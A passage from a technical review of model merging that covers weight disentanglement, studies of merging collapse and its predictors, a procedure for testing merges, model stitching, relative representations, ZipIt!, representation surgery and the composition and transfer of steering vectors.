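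A distilled model is harder to change later than a merged one. A merged model has a known relation to its specialists, so a developer who has saved their task vectors can replace one and repeat the merge in minutes. A distilled student contains no separate term for any teacher, so replacing the maths specialist means training the student again, and removing the specialist's influence becomes an unlearning problem.

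*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines merging with distillation. Its method merges the weights of five specialists derived from the same vision-language model, then trains the merged model as a student with those five specialists as its teachers. The student starts with some of each specialist's skill, and distillation can recover some of what averaging lost.

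## Checking a merge for interference

Ten specialist models can form 1,023 combinations, counting each model alone, which is too many to test. If their updates did not interfere with each other, a developer could test each model once and predict how the combinations would perform. Because updates can interfere, researchers have looked for ways to predict which ones will combine well, and for measurements of the finished merge that show whether they did.

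### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard gave the exact definition of weight disentanglement, the condition for a merge without interference, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on the input x, let θ₀ be the base model's weights, and let A and B be two task vectors, each with its own set of inputs. For all coefficients α and β in the range of interest, the condition requires that

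- f(x; θ₀ + αA + βB) = f(x; θ₀ + αA) on A's inputs
- f(x; θ₀ + αA + βB) = f(x; θ₀ + βB) on B's inputs
- f(x; θ₀ + αA + βB) = f(x; θ₀) on all other inputs

The disentanglement error measures how far a model falls short of this. For a classifier, it is the share of A's inputs on which adding B changes the predicted class, plus the share of B's inputs on which adding A changes it. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the error was small as long as the merged weights stayed close to the base model's.

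In a single linear layer, the effects of two updates add exactly, but the updates can still violate the condition if their inputs overlap. In a deep network, interference can also come from non-additivity, meaning that the updates' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

A linearised model rules out non-additivity by construction. It replaces the network with a straight-line approximation:

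f(x; θ₀ + A + B) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·A + ∇f(x; θ₀)·B

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives how fast the output changes with each weight of the base model. Since A and B appear in separate terms, their effects add. Disentanglement also requires ∇f(x; θ₀)·A to be zero on B's inputs, and fine-tuning in this linearised (or tangent) regime can also make this more likely. In this regime, gradient descent builds A from the base model's gradients for A's training inputs. A's effect on another input x therefore depends on the dot products between those gradients and ∇f(x; θ₀), much as it depends on k·x in a single layer. If the gradients for the two tasks are nearly perpendicular, each update has little effect on the other task. Whether they are depends on the base model. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes disentanglement as a property that emerges during pretraining, and leaves open how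 it arises.

The linearised regime has drawbacks. Linearising ordinary specialists after training made them more disentangled, but their merges were still less accurate than merges of the originals, because the originals are much better at their single tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that models fine-tuned in linearised form from the start outperform ordinary ones at task arithmetic. However, they can learn less and take more computation to run, according to *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026).

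*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a certain property of a model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular. The property can't be enforced directly, so the method trains for perpendicular weights instead, which improved several forms of task arithmetic. However, finding perpendicular weights in a model does not prove that it has the property, because they are a consequence of it.

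### Merging collapse

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) use the term "merging collapse" for merges that lose much of the specialists' ability. They fine-tuned eight language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of sentence-classification tests, and merged each model's eight specialists with five methods. They also merged 25 random groups of eight published LoRA adapters for the model Mistral-7B. In two thirds of these groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%. Only one group kept the drop within 10% on every task.

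The same tasks tended to collapse across methods. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on a sentiment task started at 97.1% and stayed at or above 92.4% with every method. Accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 84.5% to between 11.3% and 19.7%. Guessing would score about 50% on WNLI because it has only two possible answers. The merged model must have mostly given the wrong answer or answered in an unusable form, which looks more like interference in the output than a loss of knowledge.

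Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. In their statistical test, differences were highly significant between tasks but not between methods. But the method can make the losses worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, DARE lost 66% on average, while the other four methods lost between 22% and 32%.

To find a warning sign, they merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They ran five inputs from each task through every specialist and measured how far apart the last-layer representations were. This distance correlated significantly with the loss for every merging method except DARE (p between 0.001 and 0.006). They also tested four measures of conflict between the weights, including cosine similarity and the share of entries with opposite signs, but none correlated significantly with the loss for any method. The paper gives only p-values. With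 28 pairs, the significant p-values for representation distance correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, and the best result for a weight measure corresponds to about 0.33. That measure may weakly predict the loss, but 28 pairs are too few to confirm it.

A geometric argument supports the use of representations. If two specialists' representations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's representation must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the larger squared distance is at least Δ²/4. Cao and colleagues show that, if representations change linearly between the specialists, some weighted average keeps the larger squared distance below Δ²/2. Their introduction presents a version of this upper bound as the unavoidable minimum, which the theorem does not support. Developers can't use either bound to determine how far representations can move before the answers on a task change.

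For groups of eight, they gave each task a difficulty score that rises with its average distance from the other tasks. They write that every collapsed task had a markedly higher score, but their figures include exceptions. In one group, the task with the highest score, 8.15, did collapse. However, two others with low scores, 1.62 and 1.94, lost between 30% and 58% depending on the method, while a task with a score of 2.78 lost at most 16%. In another group, replacing the worst task with more compatible ones reduced the largest loss from 71% to 18% or 19%, although the researchers already knew that the task they replaced had collapsed. A large distance is a useful warning, but tasks can still interfere when the distance is small.

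In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) found that translation models merged better when they all produced the same language. They fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen2.5 model to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, with a separate copy for each direction. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences they share with a reference translation. The four specialists that translate into English averaged 58 on their own languages, compared with 32 for the base model and between 46 and 49 for merges of the four. The four that translate out of English averaged 52, compared with 23 for the base model and only 5 to 24 for the merges, even though the language pairs were the same. The fine-tuned models used largely the same neurons but had changed the upper layers in incompatible ways. Putting the upper layers of the specialist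 for the target language back into the merged model improved its translations.

### Why angles and signs predict so little

Cosine similarity between task vectors is easy to compute, and a low value might suggest that the merge will cause little interference. *PermDoRA* reports that these angles hardly matter, but its evidence is weak. The merged Llama adapters answered only about 0.5% of the factual test questions correctly under either merging rule, while single adapters averaged 12% in a separate test on three subjects. Because both rules failed almost completely, comparing them reveals little about the role of angles.

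A more basic reason for doubt is that perpendicular updates can still respond to the same inputs, as in the linear layer. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (Zhang and Zhou) attributes failed LoRA merges to how the weights interact with the data passing through them.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested a wider range of predictors on image classifiers. They fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on 20 tasks each and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They computed 28 measures for every pair, then fitted a weighted sum of these to predict how much accuracy the merge would keep. They tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The average correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and method, so the predictions explained roughly a fifth to half of the variation.

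Loss gradients were the most reliable signal. They measure how each specialist's error would change if its weights or inputs changed slightly. Specialists with similar gradients merged better. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for one model size and 0.13 for the other. Removing the angles, lengths and distances of the task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01. Measures of the representations mattered for only one of the two models, so the results of Cao and colleagues may not carry over to every kind of model.

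Pairs also merged better when their strongest updates responded to similar input directions. This conflicts with the idea that updates should be perpendicular, but it is consistent with the single linear layer case. Overlap is harmful if the two updates change the output in different directions, and harmless or even useful if both tasks need a similar change.

Zhou and colleagues found that the best predictors of merging success varied with the method, so they reject the idea that a model is simply mergeable or not. The best predictors differed even between plain averaging and task arithmetic, although for two specialists both methods move the base model in the same direction and can differ only in how far they move it.

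### The size of the updates

Distance from the base model is central to a score that Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compute from the weights alone. They first scale all the task vectors down to the length of the shortest. For each weight, they then take the variance of the specialists' changes. Changes of 4 and 2 have a variance of 1, for example, while −1 and 3 have a variance of 4. With Ī as the average variance over the feed-forward layers, K as the number of specialists and c as the coefficient that multiplies their average, the score is

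c √(Ī / K)

The formula treats the disagreement between specialists as random noise. Averaging K noisy updates divides the noise variance by K, and the coefficient c scales what remains.

Lee and colleagues examined 22 merges. Seven were destructive, meaning that the model's average over six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's or that it became very poor at predicting text. The other 15 stayed within about a point of the base model or improved on it. Five of the destructive merges and none of the others scored above a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³. In the table, the opposing share is the part of the variance that comes from changes with opposite signs.

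| Specialists merged | Score (× 10⁻³) | Opposing share | Base model | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths, code | 4.25 | 0.29 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths, finance | 0.65 | 0.04 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: code, code with instruction tuning | 0.19 | 0.01 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B: maths, chat | 0.23 | 0.35 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths, code, instructions | 0.04 | 0.44 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
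| Qwen2.5-7B: eight specialists the researchers trained | 0.003 | 0.72 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Sign conflict predicted interference worse than chance. The merge with the largest share of opposing changes was harmless, while two of the most harmful merges had almost none. This share doesn't account for the size of the changes, and tiny updates can have opposite signs on most weights without doing any damage.

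The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them, and 12 predictions were correct. Always predicting "harmless" would have been correct for nine of the 14. Both errors were collapses that the score failed to predict, shown in the second and third rows of the table.

The score may mostly detect large updates. The average squared size of the updates separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as their variance did. Four of the five merges above the threshold included a Qwen2.5 code specialist, and 28 public pairs without a code specialist all scored below half the threshold. Adding an instruction-tuned model to the maths and code pair made the merge harmless, most likely because the added model's short task vector caused the method to shrink the other two task vectors.

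Improving specialist models can also make their merge worse. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. Merging them was harmless at first. Further training at a higher learning rate made each copy better at its own subject, but the merged model then scored 20 points below the base model.

Their repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks every entry by an amount that depends on how much the specialists disagree in that layer. Entries smaller than this amount become zero. For the 7B maths and code merge, PRISM raised the average score from 49.5 to 67.8, almost the base model's 68.0. The remaining update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Scaling the plain average down to the same length gave 68.1, so most of the recovery came from staying close to the base model. PRISM did add a modest gain in programming,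 scoring 65.9 on the HumanEval test, compared with 62.2 for the scaled average and 62.8 for the base model. But it lost much of the maths skill, scoring 30.2 on a set of competition problems, compared with 53.6 for the maths specialist.

### Measuring non-additivity in the merged model

Once a merge exists, a developer can compare its behaviour with what the separate updates would predict. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, developed a procedure for this and tested it mainly on small Qwen2.5 models:

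1. **Train the updates.** They trained a LoRA adapter for each task on 3,000 examples, with three random seeds, and rescaled the updates to equal length. Otherwise a small update might look additive merely because it hardly changes the model.
2. **Build a grid of merges.** For two updates Dₐ and D_b, they evaluated θ₀ + αDₐ + βD_b with α and β each taking the seven values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives 49 models, including the base model and the two paths along which only one update is present.
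3. **Predict the joint effect.** For each prompt, they recorded the logits for the first token of the answer, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The additive prediction is logit(α, 0) + logit(0, β) − logit(0, 0). If a token's logit is 1.0 in the base model, 1.5 with the first update and 0.7 with the second, the prediction for both together is 1.2.
4. **Compare.** They converted the predicted logits into probabilities and measured how far the merged model's probabilities differed from them, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They averaged over 60 prompts and the 36 grid points where both updates are present.
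5. **Normalise.** They divided the result by the average divergence between the merged model and the base model. The quotient is the interaction ratio.

The prediction uses the actual model at each point along the two single-update paths, so if doubling one update more than doubles its effect, that does not count as interaction.

The researchers compared a merge of code and safety updates with a merge of code and maths updates. The table shows the results for the model with 1.5 billion weights.

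| Prompts | Updates merged | Divergence from prediction | Divergence from base | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code + maths | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | Code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Maths | Code + maths | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Maths | Code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |

On code prompts, the ratio for code and safety was 6.0 percentage points higher, but on maths prompts the difference was only 0.1. Whether two updates combine additively therefore depends on the prompts as well as the updates. On maths prompts, the code and safety merge still departed more than twice as far from the prediction (third column), but the ratios are nearly equal because this merge had also moved more than twice as far from the base model.

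On code prompts, the difference was 9.5 points for a model with seven billion weights and 4.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 4.4 points for the smallest model when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights instead of using LoRA. On maths prompts, the difference reached 2.0 points for the model with seven billion weights, so the near-zero result does not hold at every model size.

The ratio also doesn't measure harm. A random update of the same length combined almost perfectly with the code update, with a ratio of at most 0.5%. The highest average on code prompts, 9.3%, came from two updates trained for the same task with different seeds, although model soups average such pairs with good results. The grid includes merges that move twice as far in nearly the same direction, which may explain part of the high average.

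Before training on summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues also predicted that both tasks would interact strongly with safety and instruction-following and weakly with maths. All eight comparisons between a "strong" and a "weak" pair came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompts. However, the comparisons are not independent because the pairs share adapters, and the exact test gives a 1 in 12 probability of such a result by chance. Only four of the eight predictions were right on code prompts alone, and three on maths prompts alone.

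### The effect of the prompt format

Most evaluations of merged models put each question into a template, a fixed text that marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. Zhu and colleagues took 60 public coding prompts and measured the same difference between the two merges in three formats. With the bare prompts, the ratio for code and safety was 6.9 points higher than for code and maths. In the instruction template used to train the adapters, the difference fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template not used in training, it was 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted it would shrink there too.

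Running the generated programs gave inconclusive results. The same kind of contrast, computed from the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt, was 4.1 points on one benchmark and −0.1 on the other. The uncertainty was large enough that there could be no difference or a moderate one.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion paper, explains why the ratio drops in the training template. The template reproduces the conditions under which the updates were trained, so they act strongly. The divergence from the base model, which is the ratio's denominator, rose about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the divergence from the additive prediction, the numerator, did not shrink. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, but a text of the same length without an instruction did not.

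Interference can still show up in the training template, where the ratio rose from 0.003 to 0.82 with six updates instead of two.

### What causes the damage

The companion paper also asks whether non-additivity is what makes a merge collapse. At each layer, Zhu computed the part of the representation that the separate updates do not account for:

I = h(both) − h(A only) − h(B only) + h(neither)

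Here h is the vector of activations entering the layer. Subtracting I from the merged model's activations removes the interaction at that point. In merges that worked, this brought the output closer to the additive prediction only when done near the end of the network. After an early subtraction, later layers recreated the interaction almost completely.

In collapsed merges, removing the interaction did not restore performance. Removing it before the output left the smaller model's code score unchanged and recovered at most 4% of the lost performance in the seven-billion-parameter model. The model still failed when Zhu removed the interaction at every position throughout generation. The updates' separate effects were enough to cause the collapse. This is consistent with the failure of the house-number classifier after Ramesh and colleagues added seven other task vectors.

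The interaction ratio therefore did not help choose between merging methods. Zhu compared task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and simple trimming on merges that had degraded badly. Their ratios, measured against a common prediction, were nearly identical, although their task scores differed widely. Ranking the methods by the distance between the merged model's late-layer representations and the specialist's matched their ranking by task score almost perfectly in the smaller model and perfectly in the larger one. A perfect ranking of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck, so the result needs confirmation on more methods, but it agrees with what Cao and colleagues found before merging.

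The interaction ratio has further limits. Three seeds can show whether a result keeps the same direction but give little statistical certainty. The main measure covers only the first token. On public maths problems it showed almost no difference, but a check over whole reference answers found a difference of 1.9 points. The additive prediction applies only to merges that add updates. With TIES, which shortens and alters the combined update, the prediction overshot and the results no longer followed the same pattern.

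### A testing procedure

These results support checking a merge in the following order:

1. **Compare the sizes of the updates.** The variance score takes minutes on an ordinary processor. A high value is a reason to lower the coefficient or leave out the largest update. A low value does not clear the merge, as the two missed collapses show.
2. **Compare the specialists on shared inputs.** Run a few examples from every task through each specialist and measure the distances between late-layer representations. With labelled examples, compare loss gradients too. A specialist far from all the others deserves a separate test, especially if it has to produce a different kind of output.
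3. **Test the merge against the right model for each input.** On A's inputs, compare the merged model with specialist A, on B's inputs with specialist B, and on unrelated inputs with the base model. These comparisons follow the definition of disentanglement directly and cover both additive and non-additive interference. Include the late-layer representations as well as the answers.
4. **Vary the prompt format.** Use bare prompts, the training template and whatever format the eventual users will have, and report the results separately.
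5. **Measure non-additivity if single-update tests are to stand in for tests of combinations.** Compare the merge with a control pair that shares one of its updates, at equal update lengths, and report both divergences as well as their ratio. Measurements inside the network need 32-bit arithmetic: Zhu found that 75–90% of one measure of interaction at 16-bit precision was rounding error.
6. **Score complete answers.** *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes merges of a domain adapter and an instruction adapter in which reasoning traces leaked into the output, a fault that a multiple-choice test could miss. Include a control in which the plain average is scaled down until it lies as close to the base model as the merge does. If the control scores just as well, the merging method has avoided damage without preserving more of the specialists' skills. Safety needs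 its own tests, since adding a safety-trained update does not guarantee that the merged model behaves safely.

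## Joining models at their internal representations

Averaging weights works for models fine-tuned from the same base model, and sometimes for separately trained networks with the same architecture if their hidden units are first reordered to match. Neither method works if the networks differ in width or design. A developer can still connect such networks through their activations, because a layer's output depends only on the vector it receives, regardless of what produced that vector.

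### Model stitching

A stitched model runs an input through the lower layers of network B, converts the resulting activations with a small trained map s, and passes them to the upper layers of network A. Both networks stay frozen, and only the map learns. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by the stitching penalty:

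penalty = min over s of Loss(A_upper(s(B_lower(x)))) − Loss(A(x))

Bansal and colleagues kept s linear, since a more powerful map could learn the task by itself. As a check, they used an untrained network as the lower half, and the penalty was high, especially when they stitched at later layers. The penalty was low between trained image classifiers. Stitching together networks with different random starting weights reduced accuracy by at most about 3%, and joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them reduced it by at most about 5%. Lower layers from a network trained on more data improved the network that received them. They took these results as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations.

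A low stitching loss shows that a simple map can turn B's activations into vectors from which A's upper layers produce the right answers, but it doesn't show that A and B represent the same things. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitches could reach high accuracy even from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. The map was probably producing activations that led to similar answers but differed from those the earlier layer normally receives.

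Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks that could not have learned the same things. They trained one network to tell plain colour patches apart and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale handwritten digits, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. In a second test, without a lower network, they made thousands of examples by adding noise to one random vector per class, and fed these through a stitch into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 4.8% when the examples were stitched in before the first block of layers, but 100% from the fourth block onwards.

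Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points that the upper layers assign to the ten required classes. This holds regardless of why the examples form clusters. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise, which made the clusters overlap.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For every training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until B's lower layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the original. They train the stitch to reproduce A's outputs on these artificial images, then test it on ordinary images. If A relies on a feature that B ignores, A's outputs for the original and artificial images will differ, and the stitch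 will learn the wrong correspondence. One of their networks had learned to classify pictures by a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching rated its deep layers as highly similar to those of a normal classifier, but under the stricter test the agreement fell to chance. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of similarity to check the results against.

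Stitching needs enough inputs to train the map, and usually labels too. When stitching fails, the loss is high either because no suitable linear map exists or because training did not find one.

So far, stitching has been of little use for building better language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined the lower layers of GPT-2 small to the upper layers of GPT-2 medium. The combination had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and clearly worse than the medium one (2.77). A combination of two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, had a loss of 3.28, worse than either original (2.52 and 2.36). The researchers trained the maps connecting the models to reproduce activations rather than predict text, so these figures may understate what stitching can achieve.

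### Relative representations

A stitch has to be trained for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by changing the coordinates. They choose a fixed set of K anchor inputs and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_K)))

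Here e(x) is the encoder's vector for the input x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose one encoder represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a new input as (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the new input's cosines with the anchors are the dot products, 0.8 and 0.96, and its relative representation is (0.8, 0.96). A second encoder has learned the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. It represents the anchors as (0, 2) and (−1.6, 1.2), and the new input as (−1.2, 1.6). A decoder (the part that turns representations into answers) trained on the first encoder's vectors would not give sensible answers for (−1.2, 1.6). But the cosines are 3.2/4 = 0.8 and 3.84/4 = 0.96, as before, so a decoder trained on relative representations works with either encoder.

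The match depends on the second space being a rotated, mirrored or evenly rescaled copy of the first. If the second encoder had doubled only the first coordinate, the first cosine would be 0.94 instead of 0.8. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount and direction would also change the cosines, although networks often centre their activations. The method also discards each vector's length, and it cannot distinguish all inputs if there are too few anchors.

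Moschella and colleagues tested the method on product reviews. They trained a classifier on top of an English encoder to sort reviews into positive and negative, then swapped in encoders for other languages, using translated reviews as anchors. The classifier scored 90.1 out of 100 with the English encoder, 82.8 with the Spanish one, 78.5 with the French one and 65.7 with the Japanese one. With ordinary representations, the three swapped-in encoders gave scores between 44 and 54, about as good as guessing. Swapping encoders lowered the score more on images. An ImageNet classifier scored 78.9 with the encoder it was trained on and 48.3 with a smaller encoder of the same type.

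Existing encoders can stay as they are, but the decoder has to be trained on relative representations from the start. The method also needs corresponding inputs for the two encoders. Two English encoders can use the same anchor sentences, while an English and a Japanese encoder need translations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) bases the whole approach on this correspondence. When the method fails, the decoder scores lower with the new encoder than with its own. Comparing the two encoders' relative representations of the same inputs can reveal the problem earlier, without labels.

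### ZipIt!: fusing features that behave alike

ZipIt!, which Stoica, Bolya and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges two networks of the same architecture that learned different tasks from different starting weights. It produces new layers, whereas stitching and relative representations leave each network's layers intact.

At each layer, ZipIt! puts the features (hidden units) of both networks in one list and measures the correlation between every pair over a sample of inputs. It then pairs them off, starting with the highest correlation, and replaces each pair with its average. The next layer receives this average in place of both originals. If each network had n features at a given layer, the merged network also has n at that layer.

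Unlike permutation alignment, ZipIt! can pair two features from the same network. Suppose one network classifies dog breeds and has two features that respond to fur, while another classifies cars and has two that respond to wheels. Permutation alignment has to match each fur feature with a wheel feature, and averaging them blurs both. ZipIt! can merge the two fur features with each other, and likewise the two wheel features. Merging the fur features loses no information if they always have the same value.

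Networks for different tasks tend to share more in their early layers, which detect edges and textures, than in their late ones. ZipIt! can therefore stop merging at a chosen layer and keep the remaining layers of both networks as separate branches. This takes more computation than a full merge because part of the model exists twice. If no layers are merged, the result is an ensemble. Stoica and colleagues reported that partial merging and merging within a network together improved on earlier methods by 20–60%.

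ZipIt! needs sample inputs from both tasks but no labels and no further training. Low correlations in the last feature pairs it matches suggest that it has started to merge unrelated features. The developer can then merge fewer layers and check whether accuracy on each task recovers.

### Representation surgery: correcting a finished merge

Representation surgery starts from a model that somebody has already merged by one of the weight-based methods. Yang and colleagues, who also wrote the survey of merging cited earlier, proposed it in 2024 after observing that a merged model's activations differ systematically from those of its specialists, the kind of gap that Cao and colleagues linked to merging collapse. For each task, they add a small module after the last layer of the merged encoder:

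corrected h = h − W_up relu(W_down h)

W_down reduces the activations h to a few numbers, and W_up expands them again, much like a LoRA adapter with a nonlinear step in the middle. Training adjusts only these two matrices, to bring the corrected activations as close as possible to the specialist's on the same inputs.

How much the module can repair depends on how merging changed the activations. If merging shifted them all by the same amount, the module can learn the shift and subtract it. But if a photograph of a 3 and one of an 8 now produce the same h, no function of h can separate them. The distance that remains between the corrected and specialist activations on new inputs shows which case applies.

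The method requires, at least during training, the original specialists for comparison and unlabelled inputs from every task. It also requires identifying which task each input belongs to, because each task has its own module. A developer can add or remove a module without changing the others, but replacing one of the merged specialists changes h for all tasks, so every module must be refitted.

### Merging models for different modalities

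A model that answers questions about pictures usually consists of an image encoder and a language model that receives the encoder's output. An audio model has an audio encoder instead. If both models started from the same language model, a developer can merge their language models and keep the encoders separate, since averaging an image encoder with an audio encoder would make no sense.

In *OptMerge*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases. It covers models specialised in geometry, charts, general questions about images, reading text in images and locating objects, fine-tuned either fully or with LoRA adapters. It also includes merging vision, audio and video models into one. They compared ten merging algorithms and added their own, which removes noise from the task vectors and then optimises the merged vector with a loss computed from how the task vectors interact.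 Its average gain was 2.48%. The merged models did better with several modalities than with any single one. None of this required training data. A modality can still get worse when the average improves, so a developer should test each kind of input alone and in combination.

### Adding several steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. To obtain a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts with and without some trait, such as a formal tone, and subtracts the average activations at a chosen layer:

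v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

While the model generates text, the system replaces h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the strength. For two traits, it adds α₁v₁ + α₂v₂. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) points out that this sum does not depend on the order of the vectors. To remove a trait, the system stops adding its vector.

Steering vectors can interfere with each other when added together, although in theory they are the ideal case of separate updates. An update to a linear layer can have no effect on another update's inputs, but a steering vector adds the same αv to every input. Two steering vectors therefore always act on the same inputs, and only their directions can prevent interference. *ORBIT* (2026) measured these directions for several tones of voice. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45,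 and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. If both vectors in a pair have length 1, adding the second changes the total shift along the first from 1 to 0.55 for "concise" and "expert", and from 1 to 1.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". Vectors also differ in length, and the longest can dominate the sum.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, similes or a formal tone, from two models with seven and eight billion weights. They combined two vectors at a time in several ways, and another language model scored how clearly each trait came through and how coherent the text was, both from 0 to 100. They treated a coherence score below 75 as a sign of trouble. The table shows the average change in trait expression compared with using each vector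 alone.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: traits | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: traits | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the vectors perpendicular, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average with individually tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
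| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost a good part of both traits, and those that kept the text coherent often did so by steering less. The first three rows are not fully independent, because their methods do the same thing when the two traits work best at different layers. With four traits, most methods no longer produced the traits at all in summaries and emails. Part of that decline occurs because the equal-length methods divide a fixed total strength by the number of vectors, so each of four vectors gets half of what each of two would get.

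Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, are more optimistic. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion weights and applied each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. That layer was earlier for the output language than for conciseness. Combining the vectors for those two attributes usually worked less well than prompting for a short answer in the desired language, and the results varied a lot between languages. Another pair of vectors, which were closer to perpendicular, combined better than the corresponding prompts did. They suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine successfully. Two pairs are little evidence for that, and the first row of the table above shows that making vectors perpendicular is not enough.

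A larger gain comes from letting the strength vary. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep each direction d fixed and train a gate that computes its strength from the current activations:

h ← h + (w·h + b) d

The term (w·h) d is u kᵀ applied to h, with u = d and k = w. The gate thus allows a stronger response to some inputs than to others, which a steering vector alone cannot provide. The researchers paired nine output languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous, and tested all 126 pairs on nine models. The score combines success on both attributes with the relevance of the answer, and drops sharply if any of the three is poor.

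| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, tuned separately | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

All four steering methods use the same directions, so the difference of almost 18 points between separate and joint training comes from the gates adjusting to each other. Jointly trained gates also harmed general knowledge less than constant vectors did. Two Llama models correctly answered 70.7% of questions on four standard tests without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors.

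The drawback is that the gates are no longer independent. Joint training requires example answers that show both attributes at once, and each new combination requires new training. Even in the sequential version, the second gate adapts to the first. If a developer later removes the first attribute, the second gate may no longer work as intended, just as update B on the linear layer kept its adjustment to A after A was removed.

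For any of these methods, a developer can detect interference by scoring each attribute separately, with and without the other vector, and by also measuring coherence and general knowledge. A single average could hide the common case in which one attribute suppresses the other.

### Moving a steering vector to another model

A steering vector from one model is meaningless in another unless it is translated to match the second model's activations. Researchers usually do this with a linear map M, which they fit by running the same ordinary text through both models. Since a steering vector v is a difference between two activations, any constant offset in the map cancels, and the translated vector is Mv. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such a map to steer large models with vectors found in smaller ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*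 (2025) instead fits the map to the vectors that the models assign to output words, and uses it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with one and three billion weights to one with eight billion. The transferred vectors had a similar effect in most cases.

Chen and colleagues moved vectors for the output language between the two Gemma 2 models. Some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, with few in between, so averages can be misleading here too. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

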